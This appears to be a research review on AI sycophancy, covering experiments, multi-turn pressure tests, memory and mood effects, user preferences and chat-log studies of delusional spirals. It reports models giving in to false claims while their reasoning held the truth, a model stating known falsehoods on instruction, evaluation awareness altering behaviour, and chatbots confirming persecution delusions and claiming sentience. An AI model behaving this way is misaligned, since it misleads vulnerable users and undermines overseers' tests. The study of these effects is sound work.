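The change in whom people wanted to ask for advice looks like a one-time shift rather than a gradual build-up. It was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, but by the end people were nearly as inclined to consult the sycophantic AI as their friends and family. The trial could have missed some build-up, because the researchers asked about this preference once a week, and people had already had about four conversations by the first measurement. The survey before the trial asked about AI chatbots in general, not the one each person was about to use, so there is no exact starting point to compare with.

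Feeling understood by the AI was the only measure that rose over time. The AI kept no memory between sessions, so the rise can't have come from it learning more about each person. People may have grown used to it, or learned to describe their problems in ways that brought warmer replies. The rise is a little less certain than it looks, because the statistical analysis allowed for differences in people's starting points but not in how fast each person changed.

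The trial's closest measure of false confidence was how certain people were of their perspectives. People with the sycophantic AI were more certain than people with the challenging AI, but not significantly more than people with the neutral one. This fits the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, where the critical chatbot accounted for a good part of the gap between it and the agreeable one. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,099 people on personal conflicts. After one conversation, those with the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those with the neutral AI. So the critical AI may have caused much of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found in people's willingness to make peace, although the two teams measured different things.

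The result for self-image is harder to reconcile with earlier work. Rathje and colleagues found that one chat with a validating AI made people more inclined to consider themselves better than average. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect on this belief over three weeks, and only a weak, statistically uncertain tendency for people to rate themselves above specific people in their lives. The inflated self-image may wear off quickly. The topics may also matter, since people may feel superior more easily after a chat about gun control than after one about neglecting their sleep.

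These results don't show that the participants' decisions were sound. The researchers did not check anyone's judgement against a right answer, and participants who used the sycophantic AI reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. That advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other AIs' advice. Someone can follow bad advice without becoming surer of their own opinion, so a measure of certainty would not detect the harm.

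### Losing the people who disagree

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the main long-term danger is the effect on a person's relationships. Friends, relatives and partners can correct a distorted view, so a sycophantic chatbot may do limited harm while a person still talks to them. If the chatbot makes those conversations seem less worthwhile, the person gradually loses that source of correction, and the chatbot's influence grows even though its behaviour stays the same.

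The team's shorter experiments support the early steps of this argument. People said they looked to friends and family for care and recognition much more than to AI, yet a sycophantic AI provided more of both than a neutral one. In another experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two AIs and then imagined discussing it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and they were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small (0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations).

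The trial also found that people who used the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their social lives. On average, people who used the neutral AI felt more understood by the people around them than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic AI, the difference was only 0.13 points, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. But the researchers did not randomly assign the size of this gap, so the 41% figure can't establish that people became less satisfied with their friends because they compared them unfavorably with the AI.

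Evidence for the later steps is missing. Participants did not spend less time with other people or feel less understood by them. But time together is a crude measure of how much other people correct someone's judgement. The café owner may work beside her partner every day and never mention the lease. To test the argument, researchers would need to record whether people still discuss their dilemmas with others and whether those discussions change their minds.

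If the argument is right, a single change in whom people consult could keep shifting what they believe. Suppose the café owner hears one objection from her partner for every few encouraging replies from the chatbot, and the two roughly balance. Once she stops asking him, nothing offsets the chatbot's encouragement. Her confidence could then climb for months, even though she changed whom she consults only once.

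### Learning a fixed bias

The clearest build-up over repeated use has appeared when the AI was biased. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment on judging faces, people's own answers drifted steadily towards "more sad" while they worked with a biased AI. The AI had learned its bias from 50 earlier participants, who judged 53% of the groups of faces to be more sad when exactly half were. An image-recognition network trained on their answers classified 65% of new groups as more sad.

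The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. If the picture doesn't predict which answer a person gave, a network can improve its score by favouring the more common one. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with 3% switched, its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. When they trained it on random answers with the same slight imbalance, it classified every picture as "more sad".

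Another 50 people then judged 150 groups of faces on their own and 300 with the AI, in six blocks. On their own, they began with a slight bias towards "more sad" but soon lost it. With the AI, the share of "more sad" answers rose by about two percentage points per block. They gave these answers before seeing the AI's, so they had picked up the bias and were not just copying.

People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased. Those answers were less biased than the AI's, at about 55% "more sad", and participants also knew that they came from people. To separate these two influences, Glickman and Sharot switched the AI and human labels for two further groups of 50.

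| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" in the first block | "More sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |

Both the source of the answers and their label made a difference. Human answers had no detectable effect when labelled as human, but the same answers produced a growing bias when people thought they came from an AI. People also changed their own answers more readily for a supposed AI, switching 33% of the time when an AI disagreed with them and 11% of the time when a person did.

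None of these groups became more biased, on average, than the answers they saw, so the slope would probably have flattened as people approached the bias of their source. Sycophancy has no such fixed end point, because a sycophantic AI's answers shift with the user's views.

The same process can also improve judgement. In another task, people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was heading right. Fifty people worked with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points. Their estimates rose by 5 points on average, and the bias grew by roughly one point in each of five blocks of trials. Another 50 people worked with an accurate algorithm. Their errors shrank by 3.6 points on average, and this improvement also grew from block to block. In the main version of the experiment, people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had influenced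 them equally.

Glickman and Sharot also asked Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator, for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. After seeing these images, participants picked a white man as most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. The choices of a comparison group that saw abstract patterns did not change significantly. The researchers measured choices only once before and once after participants saw the images, so the experiment does not show whether the effect builds up with repeated exposure.

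### When the AI is gone

A bias that disappears when the person closes the chatbot is less worrying than one that persists. Researchers can check whether a bias persists with a withdrawal test, which measures people's judgement once they no longer have the AI. Glickman and Sharot did not run one, so their study does not show how long the bias lasts.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, did withdraw a biased AI. Participants classified simulated tissue samples as healthy or diseased by whether they had more dark or light cells. A fictitious AI suggested the right answer for most samples but was always wrong about one type, in which the cells were split 40 to 60, though participants could see the error if they looked. In the first experiment, 169 students each classified ten samples of this type. Those with the AI got 2.2 of them wrong on average,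 compared with 0.7 for those without it.

In the second experiment, half of the 199 participants classified 60 samples with the AI and half without it. The AI was then withdrawn, and everyone classified another 25 samples alone. The people who had used the AI kept making its characteristic mistake. A consistent error caused by an AI's advice can therefore continue after the advice stops, at least into the next part of the same experiment.

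Something similar may happen at work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues think the clinicians had learned the model's criteria without trying to. A case study can't rule out other reasons for the change, and criteria learned from a good model could improve decisions.

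A different problem appears when people lose access to an accurate AI. Bauer, Nofer and colleagues studied this in an experiment first described in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* (2022) and later published as *The Dependency Dilemma* (2026). In each round, 291 people chose between a safe bond and a risky stock, with predictions about the stock from four supposed experts. Each expert's reliability depended on a hidden economic state, and people could earn more by working out the pattern. They learned the right answer after every decision.

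The experiment consisted of 12 simulated markets of five decisions each. For the first six markets, about half the participants also saw the predictions of a machine-learning model that was right about 85% of the time. The researchers then removed the model, which they had not warned participants about during the first six markets.

| Share of decisions that earned the most | With the aid at first | Never had the aid |
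|---|---|---|
| First six markets | 71.7% | 60.2% |
| Last six markets, nobody has the aid | 61.9% | 65.1% |

People who had used the aid did worse without it than people who had never had it. They had missed the practice that taught the others how to read the experts. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 5 or 6 percentage points in the first two markets without the aid, but about 1 point in the last. Over the whole experiment, people who had started with the aid still made more good decisions.

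While they had the aid, people also followed it more and more. The probability that they would overrule it fell by 1.6 percentage points per market, and they became no better at spotting its mistakes. Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, hypothesise that this reflects a more general tendency for people to consult AI earlier and earlier, until they ask it before thinking for themselves. In the experiment, growing reliance was mostly sensible, because the aid was right much more often than its users, who would have earned more by always following it.

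About 12% of the people with the aid, or roughly 18 people, happened to see it make a mistake on their first decision. They overruled it more often afterwards, and once it was gone they chose well 65.4% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the other former users. Kuhn and colleagues interpret the early mistake as a useful correction to people's trust. But the group was small, and the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level.

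The effects of lost practice can appear within minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people GPT-5 to help with fraction problems, then removed it for the last three. In the better controlled of two such experiments, with 585 people in the analysis, former AI users solved 71% of these three problems, while people who had worked alone solved 77%. Those who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. But people chose how to use the AI, so their way of using it may not have caused these differences. The experiment lasted about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether such losses grow or fade over months of use.

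### How long changed beliefs last

Studies lasting a month or more have mostly measured skill. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a three-month study in chess clubs. Students who could ask an AI tutor for help whenever they liked improved by 30%, compared with 64% for students who received help only at controlled moments. These figures show slower learning with unrestricted help, but no drift towards wrong beliefs.

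A month-long study came closer to measuring judgement. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) asked 67 people to decide whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discuss their answers with an AI, and then assess new items alone. The AI improved their accuracy during the sessions, but they did not become lastingly better at recognising fake news by themselves. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

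Rani and colleagues contrast this with earlier evidence that conversations with AI can durably reduce people's belief in particular false claims. Beliefs and skills may therefore behave differently. A person can keep the conclusion of a conversation but forget the reasoning. The café owner, for example, might remember that her forecast was "realistic" long after forgetting why. If a person still holds the conclusion at the next chat, they can start from it, and the effects could build up.

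But the earlier conversations challenged what people believed. A good counterargument gives people a reason they can recall later. Because agreement often gives them no new information, the extra confidence it produces might fade faster than the effect of a counterargument. It might instead last longer, because nothing in the agreement conflicts with their other beliefs. None of these studies compares how long the two effects last.

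### Which effects have accumulated

Of the outcomes that grew with repetition, only the perceptual bias that people picked up from a slanted AI is clearly an error of judgement. People also came to follow an accurate aid more often, but that was largely justified, and those using sycophantic AI felt increasingly understood. Vicente and Matute's results suggest that errors like the perceptual bias can persist after people stop using the AI, although their experiment used a different task from Glickman and Sharot's and nobody has tracked the errors for months.

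The three-week trial is fairly good evidence that people do not become steadily surer of themselves just by spending time with an agreeable AI. The topics lent themselves to harmful approval and the AI was instructed to give it, yet participants' certainty did not rise. The trial might have missed a very small gradual increase, and Ibrahim and colleagues say it is unknown whether the effects they did find would intensify or level off over months or years.

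The study is weaker evidence about a single belief that someone returns to repeatedly, because participants picked their topics from a list and each conversation started afresh. The café owner, by contrast, spends five weeks on one lease. Each time, she brings back a forecast that the chatbot has already polished, and many current chatbots would also remember what she told them earlier. The mathematical models of false confidence describe this kind of repetition, but no multi-week trial has yet reproduced it.

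An AI's memory of a user could make a difference by itself. Thaler and Wang (2026), in *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, registered an experiment in which people discuss their political views with an AI interviewer and then forecast future events with the help of an AI assistant. Some of the assistants can see the interview. The researchers will test whether those assistants shift their predictions towards what the person already believes, and whether the person's own forecasts shift the same way. A longer version could also measure how much of the confidence added in one session remains at the start of the next, which would show directly whether it could build up.

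## Do AI systems grow more agreeable with use, and do people prefer them that way?

Agreement can gradually distort a person's judgement only if it continues. A chatbot might become more agreeable as a conversation gets longer or as it learns about the user, and users might seek out the chatbot that agrees with them most. In tests, current models often give in to a user who keeps arguing, and many agree more readily when given a description of the user. Conversation length alone does not seem to make them more agreeable. People clearly enjoy some agreement, but there is little evidence that they want ever more of it.

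### Giving in to a persistent user

Most tests of sycophancy stop after a few replies. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used conversations of up to 25 turns. A language model played a user with a mistaken belief and began with a question that took the belief for granted. After each reply, this model chose one of 24 tactics, such as an appeal to emotion or to what "everybody knows", and wrote a new one-sentence challenge. Another model judged how firmly each reply held to the correct position. The conversation ended if the tested model stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice, which the team calls a collapse.

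In one conversation, the simulated user believed that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal. It still disagreed with the user at turn 9 but gave in at turn 12.

The team used 100 questions that assumed a factual error and 100 that assumed a stereotype.

| Share of conversations that had collapsed | Factual errors, by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
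|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

A test that stops at turn 5 misses many failures. But these figures don't show that models become more likely to give in as a conversation goes on, because a running total of collapses can't fall. A model with a constant 5% chance of giving in on each turn would have a 72% chance of giving in at least once by turn 25.

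The conversations that had not yet collapsed are more informative. With factual errors, Claude Sonnet 5 gave in during 20 of the 58 remaining conversations in turns 6 to 10, but only 2 of the remaining 28 in the last five turns. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate also fell, from 20 of 75 to 7 of 42. Gemini 3.1 Pro got worse at first, collapsing in 42 of its 49 remaining conversations between turns 6 and 10. The models probably gave in first on the questions where they were weakest, which could hide some growing tendency to give in on the others. Still, the results mostly show that a user who keeps trying has more chances to succeed.

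The models often gave in even though they had the right answer available. Some of them write out their reasoning before they reply, and Tang and colleagues checked this reasoning at the point where the models gave in. It still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. Better factual knowledge alone would therefore not prevent many of these failures.

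The model's position weakened most often on turns that used emotional appeals (44.3%, compared with 21.6% for plain pushback and 20.0% for faulty logic). However, the simulated user chose its tactics during the conversation, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening.

The simulated user was also instructed never to change its mind. A real person who hears the correct answer ten times might accept it, or at least stop asking. The test therefore measures how much agreement a determined person can get from a model, not how often ordinary users get it. The café owner's chatbot, by contrast, went along with her plan from the start.

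### Repeating the same falsehood

Simple repetition seems much less effective than argument. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study by Jordan Rodriguez of the University of Arizona and colleagues. They repeated each of 100 false statements, such as "Cheese is green", 50 times within a conversation. Across the seven models tested, the share of responses that affirmed the falsehood ranged from 0.08% to 12.3%.

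Of the seven models, all now old, Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed falsehoods least often, in 4 of 5,000 responses. ChatGPT 3.5 did so most often, affirming 3 of the 100 statements the first time and 18 by the fiftieth. In some conversations it switched back and forth between agreeing and disagreeing.

These percentages are much lower than Tang and colleagues', but the two sets are not directly comparable because Rodriguez and colleagues counted individual responses, while Tang and colleagues counted conversations in which the model gave in at least once. Many of the falsehoods in Rodriguez and colleagues' study were also obvious, and the user repeated them without offering new reasons to believe them. In Tang and colleagues' study, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in by turn 5 in 20% of conversations when the user followed a fixed script, and in 50% when the user responded to what the model had just said.

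Rodriguez and colleagues also showed the models their own false answers in a new conversation. Most models corrected them, which suggests that the earlier exchange had caused many of the errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, corrected none of its four.

### When the user is sad or lonely

People often turn to chatbots when they are upset, and the chatbots may then be less critical. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tested this with Reddit posts about personal conflicts and unpopular opinions. They first asked seven models to comment on each post's narrator as a stranger, then sent the same post as a message from the user.

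When the narrator in the conflicts was the user, the models withheld between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of their critical judgements. GPT-5 withheld 40.6%. Shifts in the other direction were rare.

Part of this gap may come from a difference in the prompts. The researchers asked for an evaluation of the stranger but sent the user's own post without any request, and a listener who hasn't been asked for a verdict might reasonably withhold one. That explanation doesn't apply to the next step, where the researchers changed only the information the model received about the user's mood. They either put it in the model's background instructions or had the user mention it earlier in the conversation. Most models then became more sycophantic, especially if the user was lonely or distressed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, sycophancy on the personal conflicts rose by 17 to 25 percentage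 points.

The models often avoided giving an opinion instead of openly endorsing the user. Cheng and colleagues found that people often take neutral replies as approval, so avoiding an opinion may not help much. If the café owner mentions that she has felt lonely since the quarrel, a chatbot may be less likely to tell her that her partner has a point.

### When the system knows the user

Many chatbots now store information about their users and add it to later conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this affects agreement in 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each designed to draw out agreement with a claim that did not deserve it. They gave each model the messages alone, after a one-paragraph profile of the user, after a conversation of 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words), and after both the profile and the conversation.

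| Text before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Profile of this user | +6.97 |
| Profile of this user, then a long conversation with them | +3.53 |
| Profile of this user, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

The models agreed more when they had information about the person they were answering, or when the earlier conversation was personal. A long conversation about maths, science and coding made them slightly less agreeable, so length did not cause the increase. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

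The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus but 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The average increase was almost the same for high-stakes and medium-stakes claims.

An increase of seven points makes agreement somewhat less informative. The café owner's more discerning chatbot endorses 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, so its endorsement should raise her estimate that a plan is good from 50% to 75%. If a stored profile leads the chatbot to endorse 37% of bad plans, her estimate should rise only to 71%. With an increase of 21.4 points, her estimate should rise only to 64%.

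The user's apparent openness to disagreement mattered more than the profile. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used invented users and scored only one reply in each test. They cite Jain and colleagues, who also found more agreement when models had a memory profile of the user. But neither result shows that a real person's chatbot becomes steadily more agreeable over months. A profile could raise agreement once, when the user switches memory on, and then leave it at the new level. The effect was strongest when the profile came directly before the message. If a chatbot inserts the profile at the start of every conversation, opening a new chat would not remove its influence and might strengthen it.

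### Current models

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report of the model's test results, describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. It qualifies this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses, which suggests that a model trained to flatter less can become too discouraging. Despite the reported improvement, Sonnet 5 still gave in to persistent pressure when Tang and colleagues tested it, accepting 74% of the factual errors within 25 turns.

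Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to state something it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low. These instructions came from the system prompt, which the company deploying the chatbot usually writes. The result therefore concerns obedience to a business more than agreement with a user, but a business could use such instructions to make its chatbot more flattering.

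Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced both models on 9 November. In the company's audit of Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested seemed to influence a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that the system card gives little idea of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. If a model disagrees more readily because it suspects a test, its score will understate how agreeable it is in ordinary use. However, the audit covers many kinds of behaviour, so the 43% figure does not measure sycophancy specifically.

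In the broadest comparison across companies, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the 60 standard opening messages from their experiment on economic choices to 102 other models from 17 developers, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But 73.5% were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction to agree.

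The comparison also shows no sign that companies are making their models more agreeable. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 the share of supporting arguments has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year, which is indistinguishable from no change. In about 27% of cases, the raters found no arguments on either side and recorded an even split, which would make any trend look smaller.

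This is fairly good evidence about how models first respond to practical questions. It doesn't cover later turns, emotional conversations or stored profiles, where the other tests found more agreement. If companies have added memory to their products and the underlying models are as sycophantic as before, users could be hearing more agreement even though this measure has stayed flat.

### What people choose

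People who can compare chatbots directly often pick the agreeable one. In the final experiment of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, unlabelled and in random order. When asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

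People who chose the sycophantic AI were more likely to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, reasons that had little to do with the quality of its advice. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. The sycophantic AI's appeal also lasted throughout the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which people consistently rated it as more helpful than the other two and felt better after talking to it.

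Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts also suggest that people prefer agreeable AI. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of participants more likely to return was 13% higher for the sycophantic AI. But the other AI told participants they were in the wrong, so some may have wanted to avoid more criticism.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no such preference when they compared an agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it had been and said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task. The researchers carried out this choice for a random 1% of participants, which gave everyone some reason to answer honestly. The more agreeable chatbot scored slightly lower on both ratings. Participants were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference was only marginally significant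 (p < 0.10).

This is weak evidence that people dislike extra agreement, but it suggests a company would gain little by adding it. A better model made more difference. People were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o.

The two sets of results are compatible if people want some agreement but not too much. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level users like best. Suppose a user has an ideal share of supporting arguments and likes a chatbot less the further it is from that ideal. In the economic experiment, the ordinary chatbot gave 62% supporting arguments and the extra-sycophantic one 77%. Someone who prefers the ordinary chatbot must have an ideal below the midpoint, 69.5%. If the neutral AI in the other experiment gave 50% and the sycophantic one 77%, someone who prefers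 the sycophantic AI must have an ideal above 63.5%. An ideal between 63.5% and 69.5% would therefore explain both results.

That is a narrow range, and nobody has measured the shares for the AIs in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. The subject of the conversation may be a better explanation. People discussing a personal problem may mainly want to feel understood, while people paid to estimate a tax bill want the right answer. The café owner might prefer a frank chatbot for her forecast and a sympathetic one for the quarrel. Researchers could test this by offering the same people chatbots that agree to different degrees on both kinds of subject.

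People may also like agreement partly because they don't know when it is wrong. Researchers at Bocconi University, Stanford and Sciences Po have registered an experiment, *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, that could test this. Participants answer multiple-choice questions, see an AI's response and rate it, with incentives to be honest. The researchers vary when participants learn the correct answers. If participants rate agreeable but wrong responses lower once they know the correct answers, part of the demand for sycophancy comes from a lack of feedback.

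Conlon and Schwardmann found that the people who used AI most were less susceptible to its agreeableness. After a chat, participants with opposite leanings converged more if they used AI at least weekly than if they used it less often. Regular users may have learned to allow for a chatbot's bias, or they may have differed in other ways from the start. Participants also showed no particular preference for using AI on the tasks where it did least to offset their leanings.

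### When a company follows approval

A company can misjudge what its users want. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that rewarded the model for users' thumbs-up ratings. It began to withdraw the update three days later, after the model became noticeably more sycophantic.

According to OpenAI, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable user tests. Its pre-launch checks also didn't test for sycophancy. OpenAI later said it would add such tests, let some users try new versions early and give feedback, and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch even when the user figures looked good.

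The withdrawal shows that a company can lose its users' goodwill when its model agrees too much, which fits the idea that people want only a limited amount of agreement. But users' reactions may work as a check only when the change is large and sudden. Millions of people could compare the new GPT-4o with the version they had used the week before. They would have much more trouble noticing a model that became slightly more agreeable with each update, or a stored profile that gradually made one person's chatbot more agreeable than everyone else's. Ratings of single replies would not reveal the problem either, since the café owner would probably have given her chatbot a thumbs-up in all five weeks.

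## What do records of real conversations show, from everyday use to severe delusion?

Experiments show how agreeable AI affects people under conditions that researchers choose. Researchers have also used chat logs and medical records to study what happens when people pick their own subjects and talk for as long as they like. In the largest study, fewer than one conversation in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and in those conversations the chatbot usually endorsed something the user already suspected. Other records describe people who lost touch with reality while talking to a chatbot, but they don't show how many of them would have stayed well without it.

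### Rating 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. One model discarded those that posed almost no risk, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales.

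| What the conversation might distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI is sycophantic or leaves a minor factual error uncorrected | It validates a questionable belief or gives biased information | It confirms a delusional belief or gives fabricated information |
| Values | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values | The user regularly relies on the AI to judge right and wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI |
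| Actions | The user asks for input on minor decisions but stays in charge | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions across different areas of life |

These ratings measure potential harm, so if a chatbot confirms that the government is plotting against a user, the conversation counts as severe even if the user dismisses the idea. The café owner's chats, in which the chatbot tidied her forecast without questioning it, would probably rate as mild or moderate.

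About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had a severe potential to distort beliefs. Severe ratings for values and actions were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. The risk depended heavily on the subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate rating on one of the scales, as did about 5% of those about health or society and below 1% of those about software development. Since software made up about 40% of all conversations, the overall rates are a poor guide to the risk for someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel.

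The rates are also approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings, but that counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. The initial screening missed about a tenth of the conversations that should have been rated moderate or severe.

### Validation, escalation and approval

Sharma and colleagues then took 7,200 conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs and grouped them by what had happened in each. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, followed by false precision, where the chatbot gave specific answers about things nobody could know. Outright invention was rare. The beliefs at risk were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling.

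In some of the worst cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users asked whether they were crazy, took each reply as confirmation and came back with more elaborate theories.

Most of the belief-distorting conversations escalated in this way, drawing in more beliefs or moving further from reality. Conversations that risked distorting values or actions mostly stayed at the same level. The escalation resembles the feedback loop in the mathematical models, but the way the researchers selected conversations probably exaggerates it. If a chatbot talks a user out of a suspicion early on, the conversation may never reach a moderate rating, so it would not be in the sample. The result therefore applies only to conversations that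 go wrong and doesn't measure how common those are.

About one conversation in 2,100 (0.048%) showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of the belief, and most gave no sign of regret. Sharma and colleagues consider this rate a lower bound, because people often act after a conversation ends and don't come back to report it. But a user who tells the chatbot that everything now makes sense may have been just as convinced beforehand.

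Users also seemed to like these conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user had apparently adopted a distorted belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that did not fit their values, probably because many already regretted it. However, each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more critical reply.

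### Why the rate rose

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before the sharp rise, but the release alone would not explain an increase that took several months. People were also discussing riskier subjects more often, but the rates rose within those subjects too.

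The people giving feedback may have changed as well. More of the rated conversations came from users who seemed vulnerable, perhaps because people had become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles. Better models could also have produced a rise on their own, by reducing other complaints. Suppose that 5 of every 100 rated conversations are worrying and 40 are complaints about failed tasks. If a better model eliminates 30 of those complaints, 70 rated conversations remain, and the worrying share rises from 5% to about 7% even though the number of worrying conversations hasn't changed. Sharma and colleagues can't separate these causes, so the trend is weak evidence that Claude was becoming more harmful.

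It is even weaker evidence of drift, because the study looked at each conversation in isolation. The 0.076% rate amounts to about 1,140 severe conversations in the week, which could have come from 1,140 people having one each or 57 people having 20 each. The data can't show whether someone's judgement worsened a little with every conversation. The café owner's five weeks would appear as five unrelated conversations, none of them alarming.

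### The logs of 19 people who came to harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, followed people from one conversation to the next. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Some responded to a survey advertised publicly and by word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people harmed by AI, and journalists referred a few. The team left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The sample can therefore show what happens in delusional spirals, but not how common they are.

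An AI model labelled the messages using 28 categories, and its labels matched the majority human judgement 78% of the time in a sample of 560. It found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, according to the paper's results, or more than 80%, according to its introduction. Both figures are high, but the team defined sycophancy broadly. They included summarising what the user had said to show understanding, as any good listener does. This happened in 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. More tellingly, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much less flattery people get in harmless conversations with the same chatbots, mostly GPT-4o.

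The messages associated with longer conversations were mostly about the relationship between user and chatbot. Conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after either of them expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They continued for more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. Messages that attributed grand significance to the user were also followed by longer conversations.

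These messages may have kept people talking, or those already most absorbed may have both written romantic messages and talked for longer. Users and chatbots also seemed to encourage each other. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to return it within its next few messages, and more likely to claim sentience. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and one of them died by suicide.

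### Allan Brooks's three weeks

The case of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from near Toronto with no history of mental illness, is one of the best documented. He gave his ChatGPT transcript to the New York Times, and DT Next republished the newspaper's report as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) gives many of the dates.

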